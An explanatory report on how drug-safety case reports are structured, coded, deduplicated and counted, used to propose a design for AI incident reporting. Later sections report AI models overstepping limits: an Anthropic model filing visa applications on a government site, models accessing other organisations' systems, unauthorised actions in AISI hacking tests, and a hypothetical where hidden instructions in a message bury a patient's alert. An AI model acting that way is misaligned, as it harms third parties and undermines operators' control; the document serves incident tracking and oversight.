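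The sender fills in a separate block of fields for each reaction and each drug, and gives each drug a role. In the Lyon case, the blood pressure tablet is the suspect and the sleeping pill is "concomitant", meaning that the patient was also taking it but the reporter does not suspect it. Other roles cover drugs that may have interacted and prescribed drugs that the patient never received. AI incident reports need similar roles, because an assistant, the model underneath it and a connected tool may all contribute to one failure.

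The sender always gives the drug's name as the reporter used it, and adds a standard product identifier where one exists. Both are useful, since one manufacturer may sell the same product under several names. The identifiers are still being developed. ICH's guide has fallback rules for products without one, and the EU's product dictionary held 1,434,187 entries at the end of 2025. According to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), that dictionary's successor will not arrive before 2028. AI models would be harder to identify, as the three descriptions of OpenAI's internal model suggest.

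### One case number, several versions

The company gives the Lyon case a number made up of a country code, a company name and a serial number, as in ICH's example, FR-companyname-12345. It enters the number in two fields, the sender's own case number and the worldwide unique case number. If another organisation passes the report on, it puts its own number in the first field and must leave the second unchanged. It also lists the numbers that earlier senders used. Anyone who receives the case by two routes can then see that both reports describe one case.

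On 20 March the hospital writes to tell the company that the woman had taken twice the prescribed dose. The company sends a follow-up report, which changes only some of the identifying fields.

| Field | First report | After the hospital's letter | When another organisation passes it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide case number | FR-companyname-12345 | Same | Same |
| Sender's case number | FR-companyname-12345 | Same | The new sender's number |
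| Date first received | 3 March | 3 March | The day the new sender received it |
| Date of most recent information | 3 March | 20 March | May change |
| Date of creation | 12 March, to the second | 27 March, to the second | A new date and time |

The date of creation serves as the version number, so the latest date marks the latest version. This is simple, but an organisation that forwards an old version late could make it look like the newest.

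Sometimes a company changes its assessment of a case without receiving new facts. If one of its doctors reviews the file and corrects a code, the company sends an "amendment" under the same case numbers, gives the reason, and leaves the date of most recent information unchanged. If the whole case turns out to be wrong, the company "nullifies" it, again giving a reason. If it later needs to submit the case after all, it uses new numbers. Regulators can therefore tell new evidence from a change in the company's assessment. A similar label would have helped readers of OpenAI's revised notice in July.

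Anyone who passes on a case without new information must not omit or change the medical facts. They may still update the seriousness rating, give their own view of the cause, add comments and translate free text into English. Drug companies have not always followed this rule. Pink Sheet's *Pharma's Well-Intentioned 'Improvements' To ICSRs Causing Problems In EudraVigilance* reported that companies were downloading cases from the EU's database and resubmitting what they thought were better versions. The resubmissions created duplicates and overwhelmed the new system.

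The worldwide number also doesn't help match reports that start separately. If the woman's hospital doctor tells the French drug authority directly, the authority will create a second case with a second worldwide number. Regulators then have to match the two cases in other ways, such as by comparing ages, dates and drugs. Hugging Face and OpenAI would likewise have started two cases in July.

Once someone has noticed a connection, a separate field can link the reports. ICH gives several reasons for a link: a mother and baby who both had reactions, siblings who took the same drug, several reports about one patient, or a cluster of similar cases from one reporter. Each report should cite the other's number where possible. The sender gives the reason for the link only in a free-text comment, so software can detect that two reports are linked but not whether they describe one event or two. An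 AI schema would do better to code the reason, since a count of incidents should include recurrences but not duplicates.

### Seriousness and the opinions about cause

A reaction counts as serious if it results in death, threatens life, causes or prolongs a hospital stay, disables the patient, involves a birth defect, or is medically important in some other way. The sender applies these six criteria to each reaction separately, so the woman's fainting is serious because she went to hospital, while her queasiness is not. The only possible entries for each criterion are "true" and "no information", so the company never has to assert that a reaction was *not* life-threatening, which it may have no way of knowing.

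Another field records whether the case qualifies for expedited (fast) reporting under the rules of the sender's country. ICH warns recipients in other countries that the answer may not hold for them. The report therefore separates what happened to the patient from how one country's law classifies it, so each authority can apply its own test to the same facts. This separation would suit AI incidents well, because the July break-in was probably reportable in Europe and not in California.

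Opinions about cause have a place of their own. For every combination of drug and reaction, the report can hold several judgements, each with its author and method. ICH gives an example with three reactions to one drug:

| Reaction | Reporter, overall impression | Company, algorithm | Company, Bayesian calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Related | Possibly related | 0.76 |
| Second | Not related | Possibly related | 0.48 |
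| Third | No opinion | Unlikely related | 0.22 |

The reporter and the company disagree about the second reaction, and the company can file without resolving the disagreement or overwriting the reporter's view. An AI report could likewise record both OpenAI's explanation of the break-in and the one from METR and Redwood.

ICH prescribes no method or vocabulary for judging whether a drug caused a reaction. The entries are short free text, and one company may write "possibly related" where another would write "unlikely", so the results are hard to combine. The scales that experts use for these judgements also have problems. Senders also often have little to enter. When a patient or doctor reports a reaction without stating a cause, the report itself implies that they suspect the drug, and ICH advises leaving the fields for the reporter's opinion blank unless local rules require an entry.

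Two further fields record evidence, rather than opinion, about what caused the reaction: whether the doctor stopped the drug or changed the dose, and whether the reaction came back when the patient took the drug again. The nearest equivalents for software are rolling back an update and rerunning the same input. A developer can do either without putting anyone at risk, so authorities could reasonably expect these fields to be filled in more often in AI reports than in drug reports.

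Every report must include a narrative, a factual account of the case in up to 100,000 characters. It covers the course of the illness, the treatment and the outcome, and includes the reporter's own words. The reporter's comments and the sender's comments go in separate fields, so readers can tell the facts from the arguments about them. Senders can also attach documents such as scans or autopsy reports, but they must include the file itself in the message because ICH does not permit web links.

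The narrative in a drug safety report supplements dozens of coded fields, unlike the "short and plain" description that California's AI law asks for. It holds whatever doesn't fit in those fields and lets a later reader check whether the codes are right.

### Coding the reaction with MedDRA

Companies and regulators use the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), a controlled vocabulary with five levels, to count differently worded reports as the same reaction. One pharmacist might write "queasy", another might write "felt sick", and a doctor in Osaka would write in Japanese. *Introduction to MedDRA* (Sharma, 2021) explains what each level is for, and Oracle's *What are the five levels of the MedDRA dictionary?* traces "queasy" through them.

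| Level | What it holds | The woman's complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest level term | A wording that people use | Queasy |
| Preferred term | One medical concept | Nausea |
| High level term | A group of related concepts | Nausea and vomiting symptoms |
| High level group term | A broader group | Gastrointestinal signs and symptoms |
| System organ class | A body system, a type of cause or a purpose | Gastrointestinal disorders |

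The sender enters the code for the lowest level term, and software works out the other four. Some lowest level terms are exact synonyms of their preferred term, as "joint inflammation" is of "arthritis", but others are only close in meaning. In Sharma's example, "bilateral otitis externa", an infection of both outer ears, sits under "otitis externa", so anyone who counts by preferred term loses the fact that both ears were affected. E2B(R3) also has a field for the reporter's own words, which an analyst can use to recode the case later.

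Coding requires judgement, so two coders can produce different counts from the same reports. Suppose that 40 patients feel nauseous after taking the tablet, and 15 of them also vomit. One coder records both symptoms for those 15, so the database shows 40 cases of nausea. Another coder regards nausea as part of vomiting and records only the vomiting, so the database shows 25. The first count is 60% higher. If the coders work for companies that make similar drugs, one drug will appear to cause much more nausea than the other.

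Counting at a higher level removes this difference, because both coders' cases fall under "nausea and vomiting symptoms", which has 40 patients either way. But that total combines mild queasiness with dangerous vomiting, so a rise in the rarer problem may go unnoticed among the many cases of the common one.

A similar choice arises when a patient has several symptoms of one illness. ICH gives the example of a reporter who mentions flu-like syndrome with fever, chills, sneezing, muscle pain and headache, which could be counted as one reaction or six. The reporter can highlight the term that prompted the report, and the company can add its own diagnosis without deleting the symptoms, but anyone counting reactions still has to decide which terms to count.

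The dictionary also changes. For version 25.1, MedDRA MSSO (2022), the organisation that maintains it, processed 1,083 change requests and approved 871. A change can demote a preferred term to a lowest level term under another concept, which merges two reactions that analysts used to count separately. A graph covering ten years can therefore show a jump caused only by a change in the dictionary. E2B(R3) requires each report to use a single MedDRA version and record which one, so that analysts know what they have to convert.

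AI incident databases would face all these difficulties with a newer vocabulary. If a chatbot gave a depressed teenager details of a suicide method, a coder could enter "dangerous advice", "failure to detect a crisis" or "harm to a minor", and each choice would put the case in a different total. Medical coders still face such choices, but MedDRA at least makes them visible, and the organisation that maintains it has the staff to review a thousand requests for a single release.

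### A common core with regional additions

ICH advises authorities to avoid adding their own fields as far as possible. It argues that additions should not be necessary because the common format already covers unusual cases, such as overdoses, medication errors and drugs taken during pregnancy, even when no reaction followed.

Authorities still add their own fields. ECA Academy's *FDA´s Implementation Guide for ICH E2B (R3)* explains that regions can put their own fields and terms into the common file structure, though these count as "non-harmonised". The FDA publishes a regional guide and a list of core and regional fields, with rules for checking them. The EU also has its own guide. Regions can also set stricter requirements for a valid report and decide which types of attachment they accept.

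A shared core with extra fields for particular authorities is a compromise. An authority with an unusual legal duty can get the information it needs without persuading every other authority to change the standard, and a company can fill in the core once for all of them. But software has to support each addition, and another country's database may have no field for it. For an AI incident, every authority could receive a core of dates, systems and events, and a data protection authority that must know how many people's files leaked could receive extra fields.

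Regulators adopt even changes to the core at different times. They recently agreed on three new values for the field that describes the type of study a report comes from, including one for data from digital platforms. The FDA's database already accepts them, but the EMA planned only to begin revising its guidance during 2026.

E2B(R3) is a restricted version of an international standard whose general framework also covers medical devices, veterinary drugs, cosmetics and dietary supplements. The standards bodies defined this broad framework first, then a narrower, stricter set of rules within it for human medicines. AI regulators could do the same for chatbots, hiring systems and autonomous agents, though a framework broad enough for all three might leave most of the important decisions to the narrower rules.

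### From the company to the national authority and VigiBase

Europe's main entry point for these reports is EudraVigilance, which EMA runs. It collects suspected reactions to medicines sold or under trial in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Until 2017, companies and national authorities also had to report to one another. According to ECA Academy's *EMA clarification on the download of SARs from EudraVigilance*, they have sent their reports to EudraVigilance instead since 22 November of that year, and this has reduced duplicate reporting.

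If the Lyon pharmacist phones the company, the company turns the call into an E2B(R3) file. It puts the file in an electronic envelope that names the sender and recipient, encrypts it and sends it to EMA's gateway. The gateway decrypts the message, checks it for basic accuracy and sends an acknowledgement. EudraVigilance stores the case, and EMA reroutes a copy to the French authority. EMA also sends a copy directly to the World Health Organization's Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which runs the global database VigiBase. France therefore does not have to send one, as CenterWatch explained shortly before the new system started.

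If the pharmacist had phoned the French authority instead, the authority would have sent the case to EudraVigilance, where the company could look it up. The patient or pharmacist therefore has to contact only the company or the authority, not both. AI users who don't know whether to report a failure to the data protection authority or the product regulator currently have no similar system to rely on.

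In 2025, EMA processed 1,765,581 reports on medicines already on the market, of which 641,898 concerned events within the European Economic Area. The senders included 1,174 companies. EMA rerouted 469,445 reports to national authorities, including 181,894 from clinical trials, and forwarded 658,743 to the WHO. Its safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals, most of them supported by EudraVigilance data. Of the 60, 26 led to a recommendation to change a medicine's product information.

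EMA also counts reports and cases separately. By the end of 2025, EudraVigilance held 31,253,245 reports about 17,898,709 cases, because the first report of a case and each follow-up count as separate reports. Treating each report as a patient would overstate the number of patients by about three quarters, even if the database contained no duplicates.

A central body can also prevent duplicates before they occur. When a medical journal describes a patient's reaction to a substance that many companies sell, each company might otherwise report the same case. For selected substances, EMA runs a service that searches the literature on the companies' behalf, which has created more than 58,000 case reports in ten years. News stories about AI failures present much the same problem, since several developers, deployers and regulators may file reports after reading the same article.

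Privacy law limits how far a report can travel. Even without names or initials, a detailed narrative may identify a patient. The *Letter to QPPVs International Transfer of ICSRs from EV and GDPR* (2022), sent to drug companies' safety officers that December, states that narratives companies obtain from EudraVigilance are for safety assessment within Europe and not for reports to authorities elsewhere. If the company had learned of the Lyon case only through EudraVigilance, it could not simply forward the woman's story to the FDA. EMA has since published instructions on which fields senders must mask or omit, after an audit by the EU's data protection supervisor. A shared AI report would need similar rules from the start, particularly if it included users' conversations.

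### Deadlines

In the EU, a company has 15 days to report a serious suspected reaction to a medicine on the market and 90 days for a non-serious one. In clinical trials, the sponsor has seven days to report an unexpected suspected reaction that is fatal or life-threatening, and 15 days for other serious and unexpected ones. American companies have 15 days to report serious reactions that the drug's label does not list, and they include less urgent cases in periodic reports.

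In France, the company must therefore report the woman's fainting within 15 days. If it also sells the tablet in the US, whether it must report quickly there depends on whether the American label mentions fainting. The same file works for both countries, with a different answer in the "expedited" field.

EMA counts each reporting deadline from day zero, the day on which the company received its most recent information. The pharmacist phoned on 3 March, so the first report is due by 18 March, and the hospital's letter of 20 March starts a new period that ends on 4 April. EMA leaves amendments and nullifications out of these calculations, so correcting an old case does not make a company look late. It also sends companies and national authorities automatic reports on how well they meet the deadlines.

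This clock would need adapting for AI. A drug company usually hears about a reaction from outside, by telephone, letter or email, and can record the day, but an AI developer's evidence may be in its own logs. A rule based on receipt would have to specify whether a log entry, an automatic alarm or an employee's suspicion counts as receiving information.

### Nearly fourteen years to adopt a revision

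ICH released a draft of the revision for public consultation in May 2005. A year later it decided to develop the new version with international standards bodies, which published their part in November 2011. ICH's member organisations agreed on the implementation guide in November 2012.

Adoption then took most of another decade in Europe and longer in the United States. E2B(R3) became mandatory for EudraVigilance on 30 June 2022, according to EMA's *Electronic reporting to EudraVigilance* (2026). The FDA began accepting the format for marketed medicines on 16 January 2024. It planned to require the format from April 2026, then gave companies another six months. The agency's official notice, *Electronic Submission of Postmarketing Individual Case Safety Reports*, set the final date at 1 October 2026, nearly fourteen years after ICH settled the guide. A company without its own reporting system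 can still type its cases into an FDA web form.

For eighteen months, a company selling the same drug in the EU and the US had to send reports to EMA in the E2B(R3) format and to the FDA in the older E2B(R2) format. The two versions number their fields differently. Old reports can also lack answers that the newer version requires, so ICH allows one of its codes for missing information in the "expedited" field only when the case first arrived in the old format.

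The delay did less harm than its length suggests, because the older version kept working and regulators always had a common format. It is still a poor precedent for AI, because more than 21 years passed between ICH's first consultation and the American deadline, and AI systems will not stay the same for that long. The designers of an AI format should probably agree on a small core quickly and keep the parts that change fastest, such as lists of model types and failure modes, in separate vocabularies. ICH does something like this with MedDRA, which it can update without rewriting E2B.

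Individual companies must also pass tests before they can send reports, as EMA's *EudraVigilance* page on electronic reporting describes. A company loads sample cases from EMA into its system and sends them back. All but a few specified fields must return unchanged, to show that the system does not alter reports. Companies that have checked their own software carefully can finish in two weeks, while those that haven't take three months on average. A large drug company can absorb that work, but a small firm that has built an AI assistant on someone else's model might not be able to, and would need something like the FDA's web form.

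A report that passes the technical checks can still be inaccurate or incomplete. Software can check whether a MedDRA code exists, but not whether it fits the patient's symptoms, and a report with the four minimum elements is valid even if every optional field is blank. EMA reviews how organisations code and document their cases and sends them feedback. It also removes duplicates and publishes a monthly list of nullified reports so that companies and national authorities can correct their own copies. ICH's *E2B(R3) Q&As* (2025) was still clarifying how to interpret the format more than twelve years after ICH agreed on it.

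### The FDA's new database

The FDA has replaced the database that receives these reports. The old database, the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), took over the data of an earlier system in September 2012. On 11 March 2026 the FDA moved the FAERS data into the new Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), according to an FDA page on safety signals.

AEMS is meant to cover every type of product the FDA regulates. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA moves to quickly replace adverse event reporters*, the agency previously ran seven databases at a cost of about $37 million a year. The first stage brought together drugs, biological products, vaccines, cosmetics, and animal drugs and foods. Medical devices, human food, dietary supplements and tobacco were to follow in May. CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* lists VAERS, the American vaccine database, among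 the systems AEMS replaces. The FDA Group's *A Quick Explainer on FDA's Consolidated Adverse Events Reporting System* says instead that the FDA displays the vaccine data within AEMS but still manages VAERS jointly with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

The public can now see reports in real time instead of waiting for quarterly releases, according to PharmTech (2026). That may help outside researchers notice a cluster sooner, though the newest reports have had the least follow-up. The FDA also intends to use AEMS for consumer complaints and whistleblowers' reports, and to have AI remove confidential details from reports.

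The inclusion of medical devices matters most for AI, because Gailmard and colleagues would send reports of failures in AI medical devices to the FDA. Staff could then search drug and device reports together. But AEMS did not change what companies have to report, as Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes for medical devices, which have separate reporting rules from drugs. If AI software in an infusion pump gave a patient too much of a drug, the drug's maker and the pump's maker might each file a report. Both reports could end up in AEMS, but someone would still have to notice that they concern the same patient.

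## Recognising two reports of the same event

The woman's fainting fit in Lyon could lead to half a dozen case reports from people who mostly don't know about one another. Besides the pharmacist and the hospital doctor, her daughter could fill in an online form, and several drug companies could report the case after reading about it in a medical journal.

Handling reports also creates duplicates. Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*, explain that organisations sometimes fail to link a follow-up to the first report, and that databases copy cases from each other. VigiBase receives reports at the end of many chains of organisations and databases, and by January 2026 it held 44 million reports from 160 countries. *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases* (2024), a review of the field, notes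 that copying is often deliberate and harmless, since several authorities may need the same report. Copying causes trouble when a recipient can't tell that two reports describe one case. The worldwide case number in E2B helps identify copies, but not reports of the same case that started separately.

Estimates of how common duplicates are vary widely. According to the same review, about 2.5% of the reports that the WHO database received from 2000 to 2010, and that had enough detail to check, were duplicates. The figure was 5% for deaths and 11% for cases from journals. *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics* (Janiczak, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) found far more in 2,297 reports that FDA staff had gathered for 12 safety reviews. Of these, 901 (39%) belonged to 237 sets of duplicates, the largest containing 21 reports. The share ranged from 0% in one review to 94%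 in another. The sample was not representative of the whole database, but these were the reports that experts read when they investigate a suspected risk, so duplicates can mislead those experts as well as distort the statistics.

### Why duplicates do not look identical

Janiczak and colleagues checked whether the reports in each set agreed on seven basic facts.

| Field | Sets in which all reports agreed |
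|---|---|
| Country | 97% |
| Sex | 94% |
| Age | 89% |
| Suspect drugs | 70% |
| Other drugs | 62% |
| Serious or not | 60% |
| Coded reactions | 29% |
| All seven | 16% |

A rule that required agreement on every field would have missed five sets out of six. Coded reactions matched least often, probably because coders have so many terms to choose from. Searching the narratives for details missing from the coded fields raised the researchers' figures for age and sex.

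Comparing the narratives looks more promising. Janiczak and colleagues used a language model to score how similar two texts were, with 1 meaning identical. Pairs of duplicates had a median score of 0.87, against 0.48 for unrelated pairs. But when they compared only reports from the same safety review, which concern the same drug and the same kind of harm, the median for unrelated pairs rose to 0.67. Among these reports, a threshold that caught 92% of the duplicates also wrongly flagged 30% of the other pairs. AI reports would have this problem too, since two teenagers' conversations with the same chatbot about self-harm may be very similar.

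### The hit-miss model

For more than a decade, the Uppsala Monitoring Centre has used a program called vigiMatch to find duplicate reports in VigiBase. It scores pairs of reports with the "hit-miss model", which Barrett and colleagues at the centre trace to a 1990 paper on matching computer records. For each field, the program compares the possibility that the reports describe the same case with the possibility that they describe unrelated cases.

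weight = log₂ (probability of this result among true duplicates ÷ probability among unrelated reports)

Each extra point means that the evidence is twice as strong. The model allows for mistakes. Let *p* be the share of all reports that contain a particular value, such as the name of a drug. Let *c* be the chance that at least one of two duplicate reports has an entry unrelated to the truth. The weights are then:

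- if the reports agree: log₂ ((1 − *c*(1 − *p*)) ÷ *p*)
- if they disagree: log₂ *c*

Suppose *c* is 0.1. If two reports name the same drug, the match adds 4.2 points when the drug appears in one report in 20, and 13.1 points when it appears in one in 10,000. If they name different drugs, the mismatch subtracts 3.3 points, whichever drugs they are. Coders often choose different terms for the same reaction, so *c* is higher for reactions and a mismatch subtracts less. A blank field leaves the score unchanged.

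The invented hospital case shows how this might work for AI. A shared database of 100,000 reports contains one from the hospital and one from the software company about the man with chest pain. The probabilities below, also invented, are the chances that a second report would agree with the first or, for type of harm, disagree with it.

| Field | The two reports | Among true duplicates | Among unrelated reports | Weight |
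|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Same assistant | 90% | 0.1% | +9.8 |
| Date of event | Same day | 80% | 0.25% | +8.3 |
| Sector | Both healthcare | 98% | 10% | +3.3 |
| Type of harm | "Late treatment" and "software malfunction" | 45% | 90% | −1.0 |
| Total | | | | +20.4 |

A total of 20.4 means that this combination is about 1.4 million times as likely if the reports describe one event as if they describe two. The match is still uncertain because duplicates are rare among all possible pairs. 100,000 reports form 5 billion pairs. If 5,000 of those are duplicates, the odds that any one pair is a duplicate start at about one in a million. The evidence raises them to 1.4 to 1, a probability of 59%.

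Even 59% is too high. Nearly every report about a hospital assistant will come from healthcare, so once the products match, a matching sector adds almost no evidence. Removing the 3.3 points for sector lowers the probability to 13%. vigiMatch corrects for such overlaps between drugs and reactions. An AI database would have to do the same, and would need another field, such as the time of the event, for anyone to be confident about this pair.

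Product names will often be less useful for AI than they are here, because a name is weak evidence when a few models dominate the market. If both reports named a general chatbot that appears in 30% of the database, the product would add 1.6 points instead of 9.8, and the probability would fall to about 0.5%, even with the sector counted in full. The ID number of a conversation or test run would be much stronger evidence.

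vigiMatch considers only pairs of VigiBase reports that share at least one active substance and have reactions in the same part of MedDRA, because comparing every pair would be wasteful. This can exclude true duplicates before they are compared. An AI database that compared only reports naming the same developer would not have matched Hugging Face's first account of the July break-in with OpenAI's, because Hugging Face's account named no developer.

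### The 2025 redesign of vigiMatch

The older version of vigiMatch estimated how rare a drug or reaction was from its frequency worldwide. This caused false matches in countries with unusual reporting patterns, especially after mass treatment campaigns, when many similar people receive the same medicine within days. In one African country with 19,042 reports, the program flagged 42,933 pairs. Treating all of these pairs as duplicates would have left only 13,363 reports. A doctor examined 15 of the pairs and found no duplicates.

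The 2025 version calculates how common drugs and reactions are in each country. It has separate models for drugs and vaccines, and uses known duplicates to set the weight of each field. It also extracts dates from the narratives and gives partial credit for dates a few days apart. It no longer scores the patient's outcome, since a follow-up often reports a different one from the first report. In the same African country, the new version flagged 409 pairs, and six of the 15 that the doctor checked were duplicates. In a second African country, 13 of 15 were. This is a large improvement, although the samples are small.

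Barrett and colleagues measured precision, the share of flagged pairs that are duplicates, and recall, the share of known duplicates that the program finds. Recall varied between the collections of known duplicates they used.

| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Old version, drugs | 41% | 24–53% |
| New version, drugs | 54% | 40–86% |
| New version, vaccines | 92% | 80–85% |

The precision figures are uncertain. Each comes from 100 flagged pairs, and when two people labelled the same pairs, their agreement scored 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some recall figures could be too high, because some test collections came from a field for citing earlier case numbers, and the new version also uses that field. But recall also improved on the FDA's collections, where the field rarely links reports.

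Nearly half the pairs of drug reports that the best version flags are not duplicates, so deleting one report from every flagged pair would remove real, separate cases. Human checking is slow and not always reliable. In an earlier European evaluation, assessors overwhelmed by false alarms had dismissed some true duplicates. Many of the pairs that the new version wrongly flagged were connected in some other way, and Barrett and colleagues suggest that a second program, perhaps a large language model, could separate these from duplicates. This would be worth copying for AI incidents, because two related events may be evidence of the same unrepaired flaw.

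The field for earlier case numbers can link reports of different events. In a preliminary check, only 76% of the pairs it linked were duplicates, partly because some organisations use plain numbers that match by chance. After the designers restricted the field to numbers that begin with a country code or similar marker, it linked about 65,000 pairs. An AI incident number should therefore identify the organisation that issued it, and the recipient of a report should check the number against the report's contents.

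### What to do with a duplicate

HHS, the US health department, describes the FDA's own program in its inventory of AI systems. The program checks all old and new reports in FAERS. It extracts clinical details from the narratives and combines them with the coded fields. It then estimates whether two reports match in much the same way as vigiMatch.

Outside researchers often use a simpler procedure. *Pharmacovigilance analysis and real-world adverse event profile*, a study of the drug potassium citrate, followed the FDA's recommendation to keep only the latest version of each numbered case. This removes older versions of a case, but not a second report of the same event filed under a different case number.

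Once someone has confirmed a duplicate, they must decide whether to use the first report, the most complete one, or a new one that combines them. Janiczak and colleagues knew of no published research comparing these choices. The EMA merges duplicates into a "master case", which analysts count once, and keeps the original reports. This seems the best model for AI too, since either report may contain facts that the other lacks. If the two give different times for the event, the master case should show both until someone establishes which is right. Keeping the originals also makes it possible to undo a mistaken merger.

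### Incidents and reports in AI databases

The AI Incident Database already separates incidents from reports of them. A report is usually a news article or other published account, and editors attach it to the incident it describes, so further coverage of a failure adds reports without adding incidents. In October 2025 the database had about 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, or more than four reports per incident.

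The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor does something similar, using software to group news stories about the same event. This is faster than editing by hand and can cover far more news. But the software could group stories about two similar deepfakes in one week, or treat a lawsuit filed a year after a death as a new event. September's news coverage of the RubyGems attack, which had happened four months earlier, would have been a difficult test.

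American road-safety reporting works more like drug-safety reporting. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA) Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. A car's manufacturer and the company operating it may both have to report the same crash, and each may later send updates. Each report has its own number and version. A field called "Same Incident ID" links reports of the same crash, so analysts can count each crash once and still keep both companies' accounts.

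Matching reports across AI databases is harder. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, compared the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC, another public collection. The two shared only six fields: identification number, title, description, date, developer and deployer. Only AIAAIC had fields for the system's name, the country and the sector. AIAAIC had also submitted 25 incidents in the AI Incident Database, so adding the two totals would have counted some events twice.

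### One incident or twenty?

Even a perfect duplicate detector would need a rule for what counts as one event. For example, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model filed 20 visa applications on the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. Anthropic told the department in October, and an official said that nobody had compromised its systems.

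Depending on the unit, this is one incident, two, twenty or some other number:

| Unit | Count | What the count is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Type of behaviour | 1 | Finding and fixing the cause |
| Period of activity | 2 | Seeing that the problem came back |
| Application | 20 | Telling the department what to look for |
| Test run | Not public | Estimating how often the model does this |

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the company's recent cases by behaviour. One of its four categories covers cases where a model submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Grouping by behaviour suits an engineer, but events in the same category can have different victims, and each victim needs to be told about the event that affected it.

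Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) counts four incidents in which its models gained access to other organisations' systems. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, one of these incidents was an attack on a company's website across four separate runs. Counting runs would therefore give at least seven. Counting causes might give only one, because all four incidents took place in tests from the same supplier, which had connected the models to the internet by mistake.

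In another case, the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs. The title refers to a single incident, though the actions affected several people and organisations. Counting the runs is more informative than counting one incident, because it shows that the model misbehaved in 21% of them.

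Each of these choices is defensible, but a regulator would struggle to compare developers if one company counted runs and another counted causes. A company that separated its cases more carefully would look worse. A company's count also depends on how hard it searched. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of its four incidents. The company found the fourth in transcripts the scan had missed, then searched roughly 481 million transcripts without finding anything else as serious.

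Sidhu and colleagues list the question of when an incident begins and ends as an open problem. Developers could separate incidents by a fixed gap. For example, if the same system affects the same organisation in the same way again after 30 days without any such activity, the developer could report a new incident. The visa applications would then make two incidents, the first with one action and the second with 19. Any particular number of days is arbitrary, but it would apply equally to every developer. This would be fairer than starting a new incident only when a failure returns after the developer has discovered it. Under that rule, the visa applications in May and August would form one incident, because Anthropic discovered them in late September, and a developer that never looked at its logs could have a single incident lasting for years.

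A report could list each application with its date and run number, as an E2B report lists each reaction separately. Analysts could then recount the same records by run, application or victim, so the schema's designers do not have to settle every question about counting in advance. For an event as large as the July break-in, which involved about 700 agents, a summary with an attached log would be more practical than 700 entries.

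### Duplicates, recurrences and variants

Authorities can't tell from an event number alone whether a developer has fixed a fault. A second identifier, for the underlying failure, lets them separate three kinds of related report.

| Relation | In the hospital case | Identifiers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate: a second report of the same event | The software company also reports the buried chest-pain message | The same event number on both reports, and a separate number for each report |
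| Recurrence: a new event with the same underlying failure | A month later, another message with hidden instructions buries another patient's message | A new event number and the same failure number |
| Variant: a new event with a related but different failure | Hidden instructions in an attached image get past a fix that covered only text | A new event number, a new failure number and a link to the earlier failure |

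The AI Incident Database uses "variant" more broadly, for a new event with the same system and similar causes and harms, so many recurrences would also count as variants there. The distinction matters most after a repair, because a recurrence suggests that the repair failed or never reached that customer, while a variant suggests that the repair was too narrow.

Computer security already has something like a failure number. A public catalogue gives each known vulnerability a "CVE" number, which many companies can cite in reports of separate attacks. AI failures are harder to number because their causes are often unclear. Two chatbots may give similar dangerous advice for different reasons. The failure field should accept "unknown" at first, like the field for the suspected developer. To let investigators fill it in later, the first report needs to include the exact model version, its instructions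 and the tools connected to it, or at least a reference to logs that contain them.

### Matching when reports are confidential

The details that identify a case best are often those that organisations most need to hide. VigiBase no longer contains patients' initials, so the new version of vigiMatch can't use them. National authorities often hold much more information than the anonymised reports they share. Barrett and colleagues found that even a person using VigiBase alone could not recognise some duplicates that those authorities had confirmed.

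The same difficulty arises with Anthropic's October report. The company withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and gave less detail about each case than it otherwise would have. These precautions are sensible, but without the names a reader would struggle to match a case in the report with an agency's own account. The public knows about the visa applications because a State Department official described them to Curi and colleagues. Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the narrative in its crash data as confidential business information, which removes the text that might show whether two reports agree.

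The simplest remedy is to match reports before redacting them. An authority that sees the full reports could assign the event number and include it in the redacted versions that everyone else receives. Barrett and colleagues similarly expect that national databases, which have more information, could detect duplicates as reports arrive. For AI, this would work well within one authority. But matching a report sent to the EU's AI Office with one sent to a California agency would require one authority to share confidential details with the other, or both to trust a third body with them.

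Each authority could also turn an identifying detail into a code using a shared secret key. The same account number would always produce the same code, so the authorities could find matches without exchanging the number. But a single typing error would produce a different code, so the method would suit machine-generated identifiers such as run numbers better than names that people type. Anyone who obtained the key could also test guesses until one matched. The method would work only if the developer and the victim had recorded the same identifier, and the victim of an unknown agent may have only an internet address and a time.

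## Judging whether the product caused the harm: drugs, AI medical devices and AI agents

Matching the reports from Lyon shows that they concern one woman and one fainting fit, but not that the blood pressure tablet made her faint. People of 71 faint for many reasons, and she was also taking a sleeping pill. *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017) reports that a 2008 review counted 34 methods for judging such cases. Two of them, the WHO-UMC system and the Naranjo scale, are often used and are the obvious candidates for AI incidents.

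### Stopping the drug and starting it again

Both methods take into account what happened when the patient stopped taking the drug (dechallenge) and when the patient took it again (rechallenge). A rash that fades when the patient stops the drug and returns when they restart it is strong evidence that the drug caused it. Doctors seldom have that evidence, because they can rarely justify restarting a drug that may already have harmed the patient.

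The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *The use of the WHO-UMC system for standardised case causality assessment* defines six categories.

| Category | What the assessor must find |
|---|---|
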